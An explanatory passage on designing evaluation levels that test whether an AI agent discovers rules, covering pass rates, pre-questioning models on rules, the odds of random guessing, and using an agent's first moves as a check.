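The average pass rate is 65%, but only the last level, with a pass rate of 30%, tests discovery. That 30% also reflects building errors, so the designer still needs to compare it with runs in which the agent is given the rule. If a later model answered all four questions correctly, none of the levels would test its ability to discover rules, and the designer would need new levels. To compare two models, the designer should use only levels whose rules both models got wrong.

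The questions should ask for a number or a prediction. With yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries, so the designer would discard nearly every level.

A model may also fail to state a rule it knows. If it has a 40% chance of recalling a rule each time it is asked, it misses all four times in 13% of cases, and the designer wrongly counts the rule as unknown. Recall also depends on how the question is asked. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, while searching, models often failed to give answers they had given from memory. The designer can reduce such errors by asking in several ways, such as by describing a circuit and asking which lamps will light.

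The agent's first moves provide another check. If the agent failed the question about fading signals but puts a repeater in the right place before pressing the button, it probably already knew the rule, and the level shouldn't count as a discovery.
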